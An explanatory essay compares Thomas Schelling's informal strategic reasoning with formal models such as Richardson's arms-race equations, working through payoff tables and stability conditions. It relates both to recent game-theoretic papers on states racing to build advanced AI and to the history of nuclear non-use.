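# Schelling's informal strategic reasoning and formal models of AI races

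## Two ways of reasoning about a rival

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who supplied much of the vocabulary people still use to discuss nuclear deterrence. In his best-known book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he analyzed conflicts using everyday examples, analogies and small tables of numbers. He shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann. Other researchers have studied the same kind of rivalry with complete mathematical models, first of arms races between states and, since 2016, of competition to build powerful AI.

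Schelling's method, informal strategic reasoning, is to work out what rivals will do from examples, analogies and small payoff tables, without a fully specified model. A formal model specifies the players, their choices, their information and their payoffs mathematically, so that conclusions follow by proof or computation. People who apply either method to nuclear war or advanced AI have no long record of such contests to learn from, and a wrong guess could ruin both sides. Does someone who has to set limits in that position get more help from a good idea or from a fitted equation?

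AI researchers currently use both approaches. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. They present the formal framework as a way to move beyond speculative debate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) analyses nearly the same choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches people across the board. It uses four-cell tables and changes their numbers as its verbal argument proceeds. The difference is easiest to see in a game small enough to solve by hand.

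### A game with two answers

In economics, a game is a situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the other players do. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. In the example below, from Myerson's (2009) *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, two players choose simultaneously and independently whether to approach each other in a friendly or an aggressive way. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

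| | Player 2 friendly | Player 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If player 1 expects player 2 to be friendly, player 1 gets 50 points by being friendly and 40 by being aggressive. If player 1 expects aggression, being friendly yields nothing and being aggressive yields 20. Player 2 faces the same payoffs. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two, one where both players are friendly and one where both are aggressive, though the aggressive one leaves each player 30 points worse off. Because there are multiple equilibria, the payoffs alone do not determine what happens.

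Let *p* be the probability that player 2 will be friendly. Player 1's expected payoff is then 50*p* from friendliness and 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 20*p*, from aggression. Friendliness is the better choice only when *p* is above 2/3. At 60 per cent, for example, aggression is worth 32 and friendliness 30. A player can therefore want peace, think the other side probably wants it too, and still correctly calculate that attacking is the better choice.

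Myerson thinks that ruling out equilibria that are worse for everybody, as some economists have proposed, would hide the most important cases. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs every day and play this game. Custom leads people to expect friendliness on one island and aggression on the other. The payoffs are the same on both islands and everyone is equally rational, but the second island stays poor. Anyone there who acts friendly alone gets 0 instead of 20, so the island can improve only if people's expectations of one another change.

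Changing the payoffs can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. In Myerson's teaching notes on the same article, each player gets 3 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, while a lone aggressor gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Each player now does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual aggression, even though both would do better if both were friendly. In a single round, a promise of friendship is therefore worthless.

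Much of the argument over AI races is about which of these two games the rivals are in. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to the racers themselves that it resembles Myerson's first table, known as a "trust dilemma" or "stag hunt". If so, reassurance is worth attempting, as it would not be in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar result. It first lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, to allow for catastrophic risks. It then lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, which makes a decisive lead harder to get than enthusiasts for racing suppose. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the other side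 does.

On these numbers, that is only just true. A state that expects restraint gets 3 either way, and a state that expects a race gets 1 by racing and 0 by abstaining. Racing never does worse, and restraint does as well only if the other side's restraint is certain. The paper calls its tables crude. It sets aside the possibility that extinction is worse than losing the race, which would favour restraint, and it discusses deterrence and cooperation as ways to keep the other side from racing. Still, because the payoffs are explicit, a reader can quickly find the weak point in the argument.

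### What the payoffs leave open

If payoffs do not determine which equilibrium comes about, people must be using something else to choose. Schelling asked a small, unscientific sample of people where in New York City they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Any spot would do if both picked it, but more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked for a time, almost everyone said noon. He called such an answer a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Many later writers call it a "Schelling point".

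The idea went back to a camping trip across the United States with two college friends. In San Antonio one of them got out to buy peanut butter and crackers, a policeman made the others move the car, and the group took some time to find each other again. That afternoon each of them worked out, without discussing it, where they would meet if it happened in another city. In the evening they found that all three had chosen the main post office, which was where they collected their mail in cities along the way.

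What stands out depends on who is looking. Schelling taught at Yale when he ran the New York question, and many of his respondents were students who met their dates off the train. He told Steelman in a 2005 interview, *Thomas Schelling*, that students almost never answered Grand Central anymore. In the book he had written that finding the key may take imagination more than logic. Uniqueness also helps, because a couple who lose each other in a department store cannot meet at the lost-and-found desk if the store has several.

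Schelling thought that enemies can coordinate through a process similar to the one friends use to find each other, even though enemies don't want the same thing. He called this tacit bargaining, in which the two sides reach or enforce terms through actions and mutual expectations, without explicit agreement. His example is an army in retreat. If it stops in the middle of a plain, the enemy has no reason to think it will not fall back another mile. But if it stops at a river, both sides can see that this is a place to stand, and the pursuer can push that far without seeming to want everything. The line holds because each commander expects the other to treat it as the line, and neither has a good answer to the question "If not here, where?"

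The third idea, commitment, is the least intuitive. It means limiting one's own later choices so that others believe a threat or promise. A general who burns the bridge behind his own troops can no longer retreat. An enemy who sees it burn may decide to leave, knowing that the troops will have to fight.

A house sale illustrates the mechanism. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this and won't believe him if he says his limit is $16,000. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, visible to the seller, that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so $16,000 is now his real limit, and the seller can accept it or keep the house. Schelling pointed out that the seller may find the third party and buy off the bet, and that there is no sale if both sides commit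 to incompatible terms. In his example of dynamite trucks meeting on a narrow road, incompatible commitments could lead to an explosion instead of a lost sale.

All three ideas can be explained without equations. In *Thomas C. Schelling*, the political scientist Jervis (2016) recalled coming across Schelling's book as a college junior and finding that readers did not need formal game theory to grasp its central point, that each side tries to anticipate the other's response.

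### What Schelling wanted from theory

In 1960 Schelling credited game theory with helping to formulate problems and clarify concepts, but he judged its promise in international strategy "so far unfulfilled". He thought the mathematics itself was adequate and blamed social scientists for being too willing to treat the theory of strategy as solely a branch of mathematics.

Schelling argued that pure theory has a limit. In a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, players want above all to hide their intentions, and an analyst can work out good play from one side of the board. Once the players also share an interest, such as keeping a war small, they have to understand each other, so a move has to mean to the opponent roughly what the mover intended. Only a trial can show whether two people looking at the same ink blot, each trying to name the picture the other will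 name, will succeed. In the same way, Schelling wrote, no one can prove "by purely formal deduction" that a joke is bound to be funny. He applied the claim to advising players as well as describing play, arguing that the principles of successful play themselves need evidence.

Read closely, this is a plea for experiments, though it is often remembered as a plea for insight over calculation. The chapter goes on to propose many, such as war games on a map in which players can or cannot talk. By this argument, intuition alone is no better than a theorem alone for judging which signals an adversary will understand.

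Schelling also used algebra. *The Strategy of Conflict* is full of payoff tables, and working through a model in its chapter on surprise attack led him to correct his own view. In the chapter's opening example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other will, or because he thinks the other fears that he will, and so on. Schelling wrote down a game to see whether such suspicions compound. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, being surprised is worth −*h*, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking for no good reason.

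A side that holds back can expect a payoff of (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and a side that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If a successful surprise is worth half as much as peace, for example, each side does better to hold back when the chance that the other is irrational is below one half. This is the same kind of threshold as the two-thirds in Myerson's table. Schelling was surprised by the behaviour on either side of it. Nobody chooses to attack below the threshold, and both sides attack at once if either side's *P* is above it, however many rounds of "he thinks that I think" they go through.

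Schelling had to change the model's assumptions to recover the spiral. In the revised model, each side runs an imperfect warning system and decides how readily the alarm should go off. A side that fears attack more will accept weaker evidence, so it is more likely to attack by mistake, and this gives the other side reason to lower its own threshold. The burglar story had seemed complete without these details, and Schelling had to specify where the feedback came from only when he put the argument into algebra. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), judged that his model did not fully capture his intuition, because game theory then lacked a proper framework for players who are unsure of each other's preferences. Theorists later built one, partly in response to his work.

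His other famous model is also hard to classify as either informal or formal. Sethi (2017), in *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive*, describes a checkerboard on which pennies and dimes stand for two groups of residents. Each resident is content if more than a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. The board starts perfectly mixed. Some coins are removed at random, a few are put back, and the discontented residents then move. The board repeatedly ends up heavily segregated, although every resident would have been content on the mixed board. The rules can be stated in two paragraphs of ordinary prose, but the result is extremely difficult to derive analytically.

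The two ways of reasoning therefore differ in degree. Myerson's table is itself a very small formal model. The step from the table to the world remains informal in Schelling, because it takes judgment to decide whether a given crisis is this game or another, and which line on the map both adversaries will notice.

Twenty years later, Schelling was disappointed with both theorists and practitioners. In the preface to the 1980 edition he wrote that he had hoped, "I now think mistakenly", to see game theory redirected towards applications. With a few exceptions, game theorists had stayed at the mathematical frontier. A policy journal had also feared that the two-by-two tables in his article on arms control would intimidate its readers, and had made him replace them with a tortured verbal description.

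Schelling told Steelman in 2005 that economists who know some game theory are much better equipped for many important questions, but that game theorists tend to care more for the mathematics than for the social science. He had advised his student Michael Spence, later a Nobel laureate, to summarise a dissertation's theory in 40 pages and then find six to ten realistic examples of it. Spence spent much of a year on the examples and published the 40 pages. In a later lecture, *Game Theory: A Practitioner's Approach*, Schelling suggested that game theory's great contribution to social scientists was probably the payoff matrix, which he compared to the equals sign in algebra.

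### Four tests

A piece of strategic reasoning can be judged by whether it predicted anything or only explained it afterwards, whether decision-makers used it, whether it held up against later evidence, and whether anyone could have found an error in it. These tests are better guides to its quality than eloquence or rigour, which are both poor guides.

Multiple equilibria make it harder than it looks to credit a theory with a correct prediction. Myerson's table is consistent with both lasting peace and permanent hostility, so someone can say that it fits whichever happens. Focal points have the same problem, because a clever observer can find something conspicuous about any place where two armies stop. The New York question is a better example to follow, since Schelling asked people for their answers and counted them.

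The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling's books with a profound impact on military theorists and practitioners in the Cold War, but adds in a footnote that secrecy makes their exact effect on the superpowers hard to assess. As a clue, it cites a prize he won in 1993 for research relevant to preventing nuclear war, which is evidence of what scholars thought of him, not of how governments used his work. There is also some anecdotal evidence. John Strachey, a former minister in Britain's post-war Labour government, told Schelling how much the book had done for his thinking. Schelling tried to guess which of his sophisticated ideas had helped, but Strachey had simply not understood before that conflict and common interest could be parts of one structure, which Schelling had assumed was obvious. If that is typical, decision-makers may take far more elementary ideas from strategic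 theory than the ones theorists are proud of.

Grand Central is no longer the answer people give to Schelling's question about where to meet in New York. One outdated example does not show that focal points no longer exist, but anyone who relies on one has to check that it still stands out to the people concerned.

Errors are easier to find in formal models than in verbal arguments, up to a point. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a reader can check everything that follows from that number. The number itself was calibrated, meaning chosen to match observed data, but here the data are opinions. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5 per cent for human extinction, surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters of that order, and an earlier survey with a 31 per cent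 cumulative risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Fifteen is a reasonable choice from that range, but 8 or 25 would have been reasonable too, and at present no observation could show that any of them is wrong. The premises of verbal arguments are just as hard to test, and their inferences can also be hard to pin down, as the burglar example shows.

Any comparison of informal reasoning with formal models is biased toward the informal side, because readers mostly meet the informal ideas that proved useful, such as the focal point and the burned bridge. The chapter that mentions burning bridges also passes on a suggestion by the strategist Bernard Brodie that an extremely dirty bomb, a poor choice for a war one expects to fight, might have some value as a deterrent, but hardly anyone now reads the book for that. Schelling wrote in 1980 that some of what he had said must have become "trite,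 or irrelevant, or wrong", and added, "Some have." Instead of comparing his best three ideas with an average equation, a fairer test would look at what people actually argued at the time, including the arguments that nobody quotes any more.

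## Richardson's equations for an arms race

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race reached a wide readership in 1960, the year Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict*. Its inventor, Lewis Fry Richardson, had died seven years earlier without finding a publisher for his two main books on conflict. He was a Quaker and a physicist whose work is still among the foundations of weather forecasting, and he began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In *Lewis Fry Richardson*, Gleditsch (2020) portrays him as something of a loner who did much of his research in his spare time.

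Richardson wanted to know when two hostile powers that arm against each other will reach a balance, and when they will go on arming faster and faster.

### The two equations

Let *x* be country A's level of arms and *y* country B's. Richardson assumed that they change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is how fast A's arms are growing. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B. A builds faster the more arms B has, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts. The term −*ax*, which Richardson called fatigue, slows A's growth as its own arms accumulate. The constant *g* stands for grievance, which covers everything that leads A to arm regardless of what B has. B's equation works in the same way, with *l* for reaction, *b* for fatigue and *h* for grievance. The reaction and fatigue constants are positive, but a grievance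 can be negative, in which case it represents goodwill.

Arms stop growing when both speeds are zero, so that *ax* = *ky* + *g* and *by* = *lx* + *h*. On a graph these are two straight lines, and unless they are parallel they cross at exactly one point. Solving the second equation for *y* and putting the result into the first gives A's level at that point:

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*)

B's level is (*ah* + *lg*) / (*ab* − *kl*). If both grievances are positive, these levels make sense only when *ab* is greater than *kl*, because otherwise the formula gives a negative quantity of arms.

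The same condition determines whether the two countries return to the balance after a disturbance. Suppose A adds one extra unit of arms. B's preferred level then rises by *l*/*b*, which raises A's preferred level by *k*/*a* times that amount, or *kl*/*ab*. If *kl*/*ab* is less than one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out, but if it is more than one, each round is larger.

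That argument treats the countries as taking turns, which they don't do in the equations, but the exact calculation gives the same answer. Let *u* and *v* be the distances of A and B from the balance point. The grievances cancel out, leaving d*u*/d*t* = *kv* − *au* and d*v*/d*t* = *lu* − *bv*. The solutions are sums of terms that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(*rt*), where *r* takes two values:

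*r* = ½ [−(*a* + *b*) ± √((*a* − *b*)² + 4*kl*)]

The value with the minus sign is always negative, so its term decays to zero. The other is negative only if (*a* + *b*)² is greater than (*a* − *b*)² + 4*kl*, which simplifies to *ab* > *kl*.

The condition does not contain *g* or *h*, so in this model grievances affect how many arms the two countries end up with but can't make a stable race unstable. A runaway race also requires each country to react to the other's arms. If B ignores A, *l* is zero, so *kl* is zero and the race settles however strongly A reacts.

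### A worked example

Suppose that both countries have a fatigue of 2 and a grievance of 10, and that they react equally strongly, so that *k* = *l*. The formula then reduces to 10 / (2 − *k*). The table gives the level at which each country settles, and the level each would reach after 7 and 100 years if both started with no arms.

| Reaction (*k* = *l*) | Settles at | After 7 years | After 100 years |
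|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 500 | 65 | 432 |
| 2 | never | 70 | 1,000 |
| 2.02 | never | 75 | 3,195 |

Raising the reaction by about 4 per cent, from 1.9 to 1.98, makes the final level five times as high. At exactly 2, the lines on the graph are parallel, and each country adds 10 units a year forever. Above 2, the growth is exponential.

An analyst would have to estimate the reaction number from data, and the early years of a race are a poor guide to which side of the boundary it is on. After seven years, a race that will level off at 500 has reached 65, and one that will never level off has reached 75. Ordinary mistakes in counting a foreign country's weapons could easily hide that gap. Near the boundary, a small error in the estimate can change the forecast from a race that levels off to one that doesn't. Anyone who calibrates a model of AI competition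 with a similar threshold will have the same difficulty.

### The years before 1914

Richardson tried the model on the rivalry that had led to the First World War. He took *x* and *y* to be the military spending of the two alliances, the Entente and the Central powers, from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, and he took this as evidence for the model.

It is easy to see why. If both alliances have the same reaction *k* and the same fatigue *a*, adding the two equations gives

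d(*x* + *y*)/d*t* = (*k* − *a*)(*x* + *y*) + *g* + *h*

When *k* is greater than *a*, combined spending rises faster the larger it already is.

Richardson also thought the European powers had been at a point of balance in 1907 and 1908, and that slightly less arming then might have prevented the war. An unstable race can have such a tipping point if there is some goodwill between the sides. For example, if reaction is 3, fatigue 2 and grievance −10, two countries with 10 units each stay where they are. With 11 each, they start adding one unit a year and then speed up, and with 9 each they start to disarm. But concluding from seven years of spending totals that Europe was at such a point requires great confidence in the equations.

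Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains why even the more modest conclusion is open to doubt. The model predicts exponential growth in an unstable race, but a military-industrial complex that expands for domestic reasons would produce the same curve without any reaction to a rival. So would two countries that were both responding to a third. Economists call this an identification problem, because one cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

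The model also doesn't include war. One critic, Professor Piaggio, pointed out that if spending grows without limit, bankruptcy seems a more natural ending than war. Richardson replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt through an arms race, and that the strain of constant mutual threats can make the outbreak of war feel like a relief. This is an interesting psychological theory, but it isn't in the equations. Richardson also acknowledged that, by his own count, historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

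### Fitting the equations to other rivalries

Later researchers had better statistical methods than Richardson, but often not much more data. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, reviewed their attempts and complained that they frequently had to apply "almost ridiculously oversimplified models to short series of unreliable data". A good fit can mean very little in these conditions. With six yearly observations and four explanatory variables, an equation has to account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the data to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

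Rattinger also examined another researcher's suspicion that least squares, the standard way of fitting such equations, makes unstable races look stable. Mathematicians had shown that it does not if the series of observations is long enough. But arms races usually provide only a few observations, and nobody seemed to have worked out what happens when an unstable race is fitted to so few. Rattinger thought the bias might well appear there, and he advised against trusting the exact values of the fitted numbers in any case. Since a difference of 0.04 separates a ceiling from an explosion in the example above, this advice rules out using the model to predict which will happen, the forecast people would most like to get from it.

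Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, tested the more basic question of whether the supposed rivals were reacting to each other at all. They took twelve pairs of military spending series commonly described as arms races and used statistical causality analysis to check whether one country's past spending helped to predict the other's, beyond what the other's own past spending predicted. In most pairs it did not, and the two series were independent. The rest showed some interdependence, but Richardson's form of the equations did not fit them.

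This is strong evidence against calling any two rising budgets an arms race, but weaker evidence that governments ignore their rivals. Governments often respond to weapons they expect a rival to build, and a search for reactions to past spending can miss those responses. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000) therefore included expectations in *The econometrics of arms races*, their survey of the problems with estimating these models, along with identification, the choice of equation and whether the relationship stays the same over time.

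Richardson's model treats the reaction and fatigue coefficients as constants, and its stability condition has little forecasting value if they drift. In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith (2007) reviewed four kinds of model, including one for Greece and Turkey that let the relationship switch between different states. They concluded that theory gives little reason to expect constant coefficients, and that the empirical studies largely confirm this. They thought estimates across many countries may still be useful, because they can show how much one country's extra spending costs others on average.

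India and Pakistan were the most promising case. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997, measured in constant dollars, gave better evidence of a stable Richardson process than most rivalries had. The relationship then seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Equations fitted in 1997 would have described the rivalry unusually well, but shortly before it changed.

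Smith thinks the underlying problem is that Richardson never specified what the symbols refer to. The variables could be budgets, warships, warheads or feelings of hostility, and the time step could be months or centuries. The fatigue term could represent economic exhaustion, as Richardson intended, or bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a country moves towards its desired level of arms. When a test fails, a defender of the model can therefore blame the choice of data or the length of the time lag. A researcher who tries enough combinations can usually find one that confirms what they already believed.

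A model can have equations and still be imprecise. Smith contrasts Richardson's model with a 1979 article by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs on arms races between species, which contains no equations. They specified that the racers are lineages, such as foxes and rabbits, rather than individual animals, and that the race works through natural selection over evolutionary time. They also gave a reason to expect one side to adapt faster: the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner.

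### Wohlstetter and the forecasts

The idea of action and reaction entered American politics as a verbal argument, without equations. In September 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a meeting of editors and publishers that a build-up of nuclear forces by either side necessarily triggers a reaction from the other. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes him as saying that it was "precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels the arms race". Between 1968 and 1970 opponents of a planned American missile defence system used this reasoning to argue that the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overwhelm it.

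Many of them added a claim that is not in Richardson's equations. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had worked in the Pentagon, wrote that the reactions were often premature or exaggerated. On this view, American planners assumed the worst about Soviet plans and built too much, and the Soviet Union then had to respond. In Richardson's terms, constant overestimation would raise a country's reaction number above what the real threat justified and push the race towards instability.

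The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter checked this claim against the record in two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*. He compared American predictions of Soviet missile deployments with the actual deployments and found that the predictions had tended to be too low. He also argued that the total number of American strategic nuclear weapons had been falling, which was hard to reconcile with a spiral.

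The official record supports him on missile numbers in the 1960s. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, a collection of declassified estimates with commentary, the intelligence agencies generally underestimated Soviet forces in that decade. They underestimated launchers for intercontinental missiles by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, though the error was now a far smaller percentage of the Soviet force. The answer therefore depends on the period. As the two countries were concluding the SALT II arms treaty, a former special assistant to President Eisenhower recalled in The New York Review of Books that a secret White House panel had predicted in 1957 that as many as 150 Soviet missiles would be aimed at the United States by 1959. At the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had at most half a dozen, and they were barely serviceable.

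The same writer argued that the government's experts had usually exaggerated the Soviet threat, and cited a long series of false alarms about Soviet missile defences. In one case, the Pentagon took a network of installations for a missile defence system. The CIA gradually concluded that the network could only defend against aircraft, but by then the Pentagon was using it to justify putting several warheads on each American missile. The writer conceded, however, that for several years American intelligence had significantly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union was installing more than 250 silos a year.

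The two sides disagreed less about the facts than the tone of the argument suggests, because they were mostly counting different things. They still were 45 years later, in the letters collected in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). Gregory Jones, who had supplied many of Wohlstetter's figures and tables, defended them as an attempt to base policy on evidence. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had been Wohlstetter's opponent in the original debate, replied that Wohlstetter had picked the measure that suited him. Warnke wrote that successive administrations had regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet progress with multiple warheads, and that the United States was well ahead in total warheads.

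Wohlstetter's test refuted the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, since a counterexample in one important class of weapons was enough to disprove it. The Americans may still have been reacting to the Soviet Union, because a government can react to a forecast that is too low.

Whether the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States matters just as much, because a runaway race in Richardson's model requires both sides to react. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". In Richardson's equations, such a country would have a large *h* and an *l* close to zero, so it could not be part of a runaway race.

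Trachtenberg and colleagues, whose study defends American nuclear modernisation and relies partly on interviews with former officials, use Brown's remark to argue that restraint does not bring restraint in return. They point out that American defence spending fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1978 while the Soviet nuclear force expanded massively. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because in 1968 the United States was fighting an expensive war in Vietnam, and ending that war was not a concession in the nuclear competition. However, they also quote a 1981 Pentagon history that found "complex patterns of mutual influence" between the two arsenals.

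Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, suggested a more specific answer. Gray, a strategist, thought that the arms race was mainly a metaphor and that nobody had an adequate model of the Soviet-American case. But he argued that Soviet planners did react. They worked in five-year cycles and responded to the overall size of the American defence effort as well as to the tactical details of particular weapons, but they seldom answered a big American programme with one of their own. If he was right, a slow reaction might show up in an equation for total budgets but not in a study of missile defence, and the critics of missile defence were applying the idea at the level where it worked worst.

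### In defence of the model

Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not believe that governments had to obey them. Read this way, the model is a warning, and a country may depart from its predictions because its leaders thought about where they were heading. A warning is a reasonable purpose for a model, but if a failed prediction can always mean that somebody stopped to think, data alone cannot refute the model. Other theorists tried to account for that thinking, and in 1975 Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the choices of governments that plan rationally for a nuclear war.

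Richardson's idea of instability has lasted best. Before the First World War people already suspected that armaments bring on more armaments, and Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote afterwards that great armaments lead inevitably to war. The equations show that this is not inevitable, since two countries can fear and resent each other and their levels of armament can still settle, provided that fatigue outweighs reaction. A government can therefore consider the balance between fatigue and reaction as well as who is to blame.

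The algebra also gives results that are hard to reach by telling stories. Smith mentions that three countries can form an unstable group even when every pair among them is stable. Suppose the reaction is 1.5 in the earlier example, with fatigue of 2 and grievance of 10. Any two of the countries alone settle at 20 units each. When all three are present, each reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction of 3 exceeds its fatigue of 2, and all three arm without limit.

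The model's failures are on record because it was definite enough for people to try fitting it to data. Smith finds that it inspired much more empirical work than game theory did. Papers that treat arms races as a prisoner's dilemma tend to use historical examples to illustrate the mathematics rather than test it. Such models may be no better than Richardson's, but their critics have no equivalent of Majeski and Jones's twelve pairs to cite against them. Smith suggests that arms races may have no general regularities for an equation to capture, since each comes from the decisions of particular people at a particular time. He thinks the questions Richardson's model prompted would still have been worth asking.

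## Why nuclear weapons were not used after 1945

Richardson's equations describe how rivals accumulate weapons, not whether they use them. People who thought about nuclear weapons in the 1950s cared most about whether they would be used, and many expected nuclear war. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow wrote on the front page of the New York Times that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. He began the lecture by saying that the most spectacular event of the past half century was one that had not occurred. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945.

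Some explanations of why nuclear weapons were not used after 1945 focus on payoffs and whether attacking was ever worth it. Others focus on why governments kept to the line between nuclear weapons and all other weapons even when crossing it looked useful.

### The case for attacking first

John von Neumann co-wrote the founding book of game theory in 1944 and worked on the hydrogen bomb. He wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union at once, and if someone proposed bombing tomorrow, he asked why not today. Shortly before he died in 1957, he told the philosopher Hilary Putnam that he was "absolutely certain" there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

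The economist Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, treats the case for a nuclear first strike as a prisoner's dilemma that two countries play once. Each can attack now or wait. If the other side is going to wait, attacking may destroy its weapons and remove the danger for good. If the other side is about to attack, striking first destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise land. Attacking is better either way, and the other side can work this out too, so every hour of delay is a risk. The argument barely depends on who is ahead, because a stronger country can destroy most of the enemy's forces by attacking, and a weaker one may lose its own weapons if it waits.

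Many people in the American government took the idea of preventive war seriously. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unreliable country's capacity to make nuclear weapons before it became a threat. In 1953 a committee under James Doolittle, a retired air force general, recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk global nuclear war. In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war soon. President Eisenhower turned down both ideas, and that autumn he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. Public support was also low. In a September 1954 Gallup poll, 13 per cent favoured going to war with Russia while America still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen weapons.

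The United States probably had its best opportunity for a nuclear first strike in 1961, when American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only four operational intercontinental missiles. During that year's crisis over Berlin, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a first strike and estimated that only five to thirteen million Americans might die. The Kennedy administration rejected it even as a contingency plan.

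### How much one payoff decides

Peace is an equilibrium in Myerson's table because it is worth 50 to each side and a lone aggressor gets only 40. If the lone aggressor's payoff were 60 and the other payoffs stayed the same, each country would do better to attack whatever it expected its rival to do. Attacking a peaceful rival would yield 60 instead of 50, and attacking an aggressive one would yield 20 instead of nothing. The peaceful equilibrium would disappear, and von Neumann's conclusion would follow.

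More generally, suppose the lone aggressor's payoff is *T* and the other side will be friendly with probability *p*. The expected payoff is then 50*p* from friendliness and *Tp* + 20(1 − *p*) from aggression, so friendliness is better only when *p* is greater than 20 / (70 − *T*).

| Lone aggressor's payoff | Friendliness is better if the chance that the other side is friendly exceeds |
|---|---|
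| 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 49 | 95% |
| 60 | no chance is high enough |

If a country values peace at 50 and a successful surprise attack at 49, it should stay peaceful only when it is almost sure that its rival will too. If it values the attack above 50, it should attack even a rival that it knows to be peaceful. The case for a first strike therefore depends on whether a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, which cannot be determined mathematically. Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, thought that even the acknowledged victor of a global nuclear war would suffer so much destruction that it could not have representative government for at least two decades. On that view, a successful surprise attack is worth well below 50.

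A secure second-strike force, which would survive a surprise attack and could still retaliate, changes the table further. The missile submarines that the United States first deployed in 1960 are an example. If an attack followed by retaliation leaves both sides at 20, the same as if they had attacked each other at the same moment, then attacking a peaceful country yields 20 instead of 60, and a country that waits and is hit ends up with 20 instead of 0. Waiting is then worth 50*p* + 20(1 − *p*), and attacking is worth 20 whatever the other side does, so waiting is better if there is any chance that the other side is peaceful. The secure force removes the temptation to attack and most of the fear, because a country that waits no longer loses anything by letting the other side go first.

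Repeated play can have a similar effect. Myerson imagines two players who play his prisoner's dilemma once and then a trust dilemma. Each is friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. A player who is aggressive alone in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5 instead of 3, but then gets 2 instead of 5 in the trust dilemma. The loss of 3 outweighs the gain of 2, so restraint is rational in the prisoner's dilemma, although it would be irrational if the game ended there.

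Repetition can encourage restraint only if there is a next game. Field thinks it is a poor model for two countries with hydrogen bombs, since the first attack might be the last move either of them makes. It seems a better model for a smaller temptation, such as using one nuclear weapon against a country that has none, because the attacker would still have to deal afterwards with the countries that had watched.

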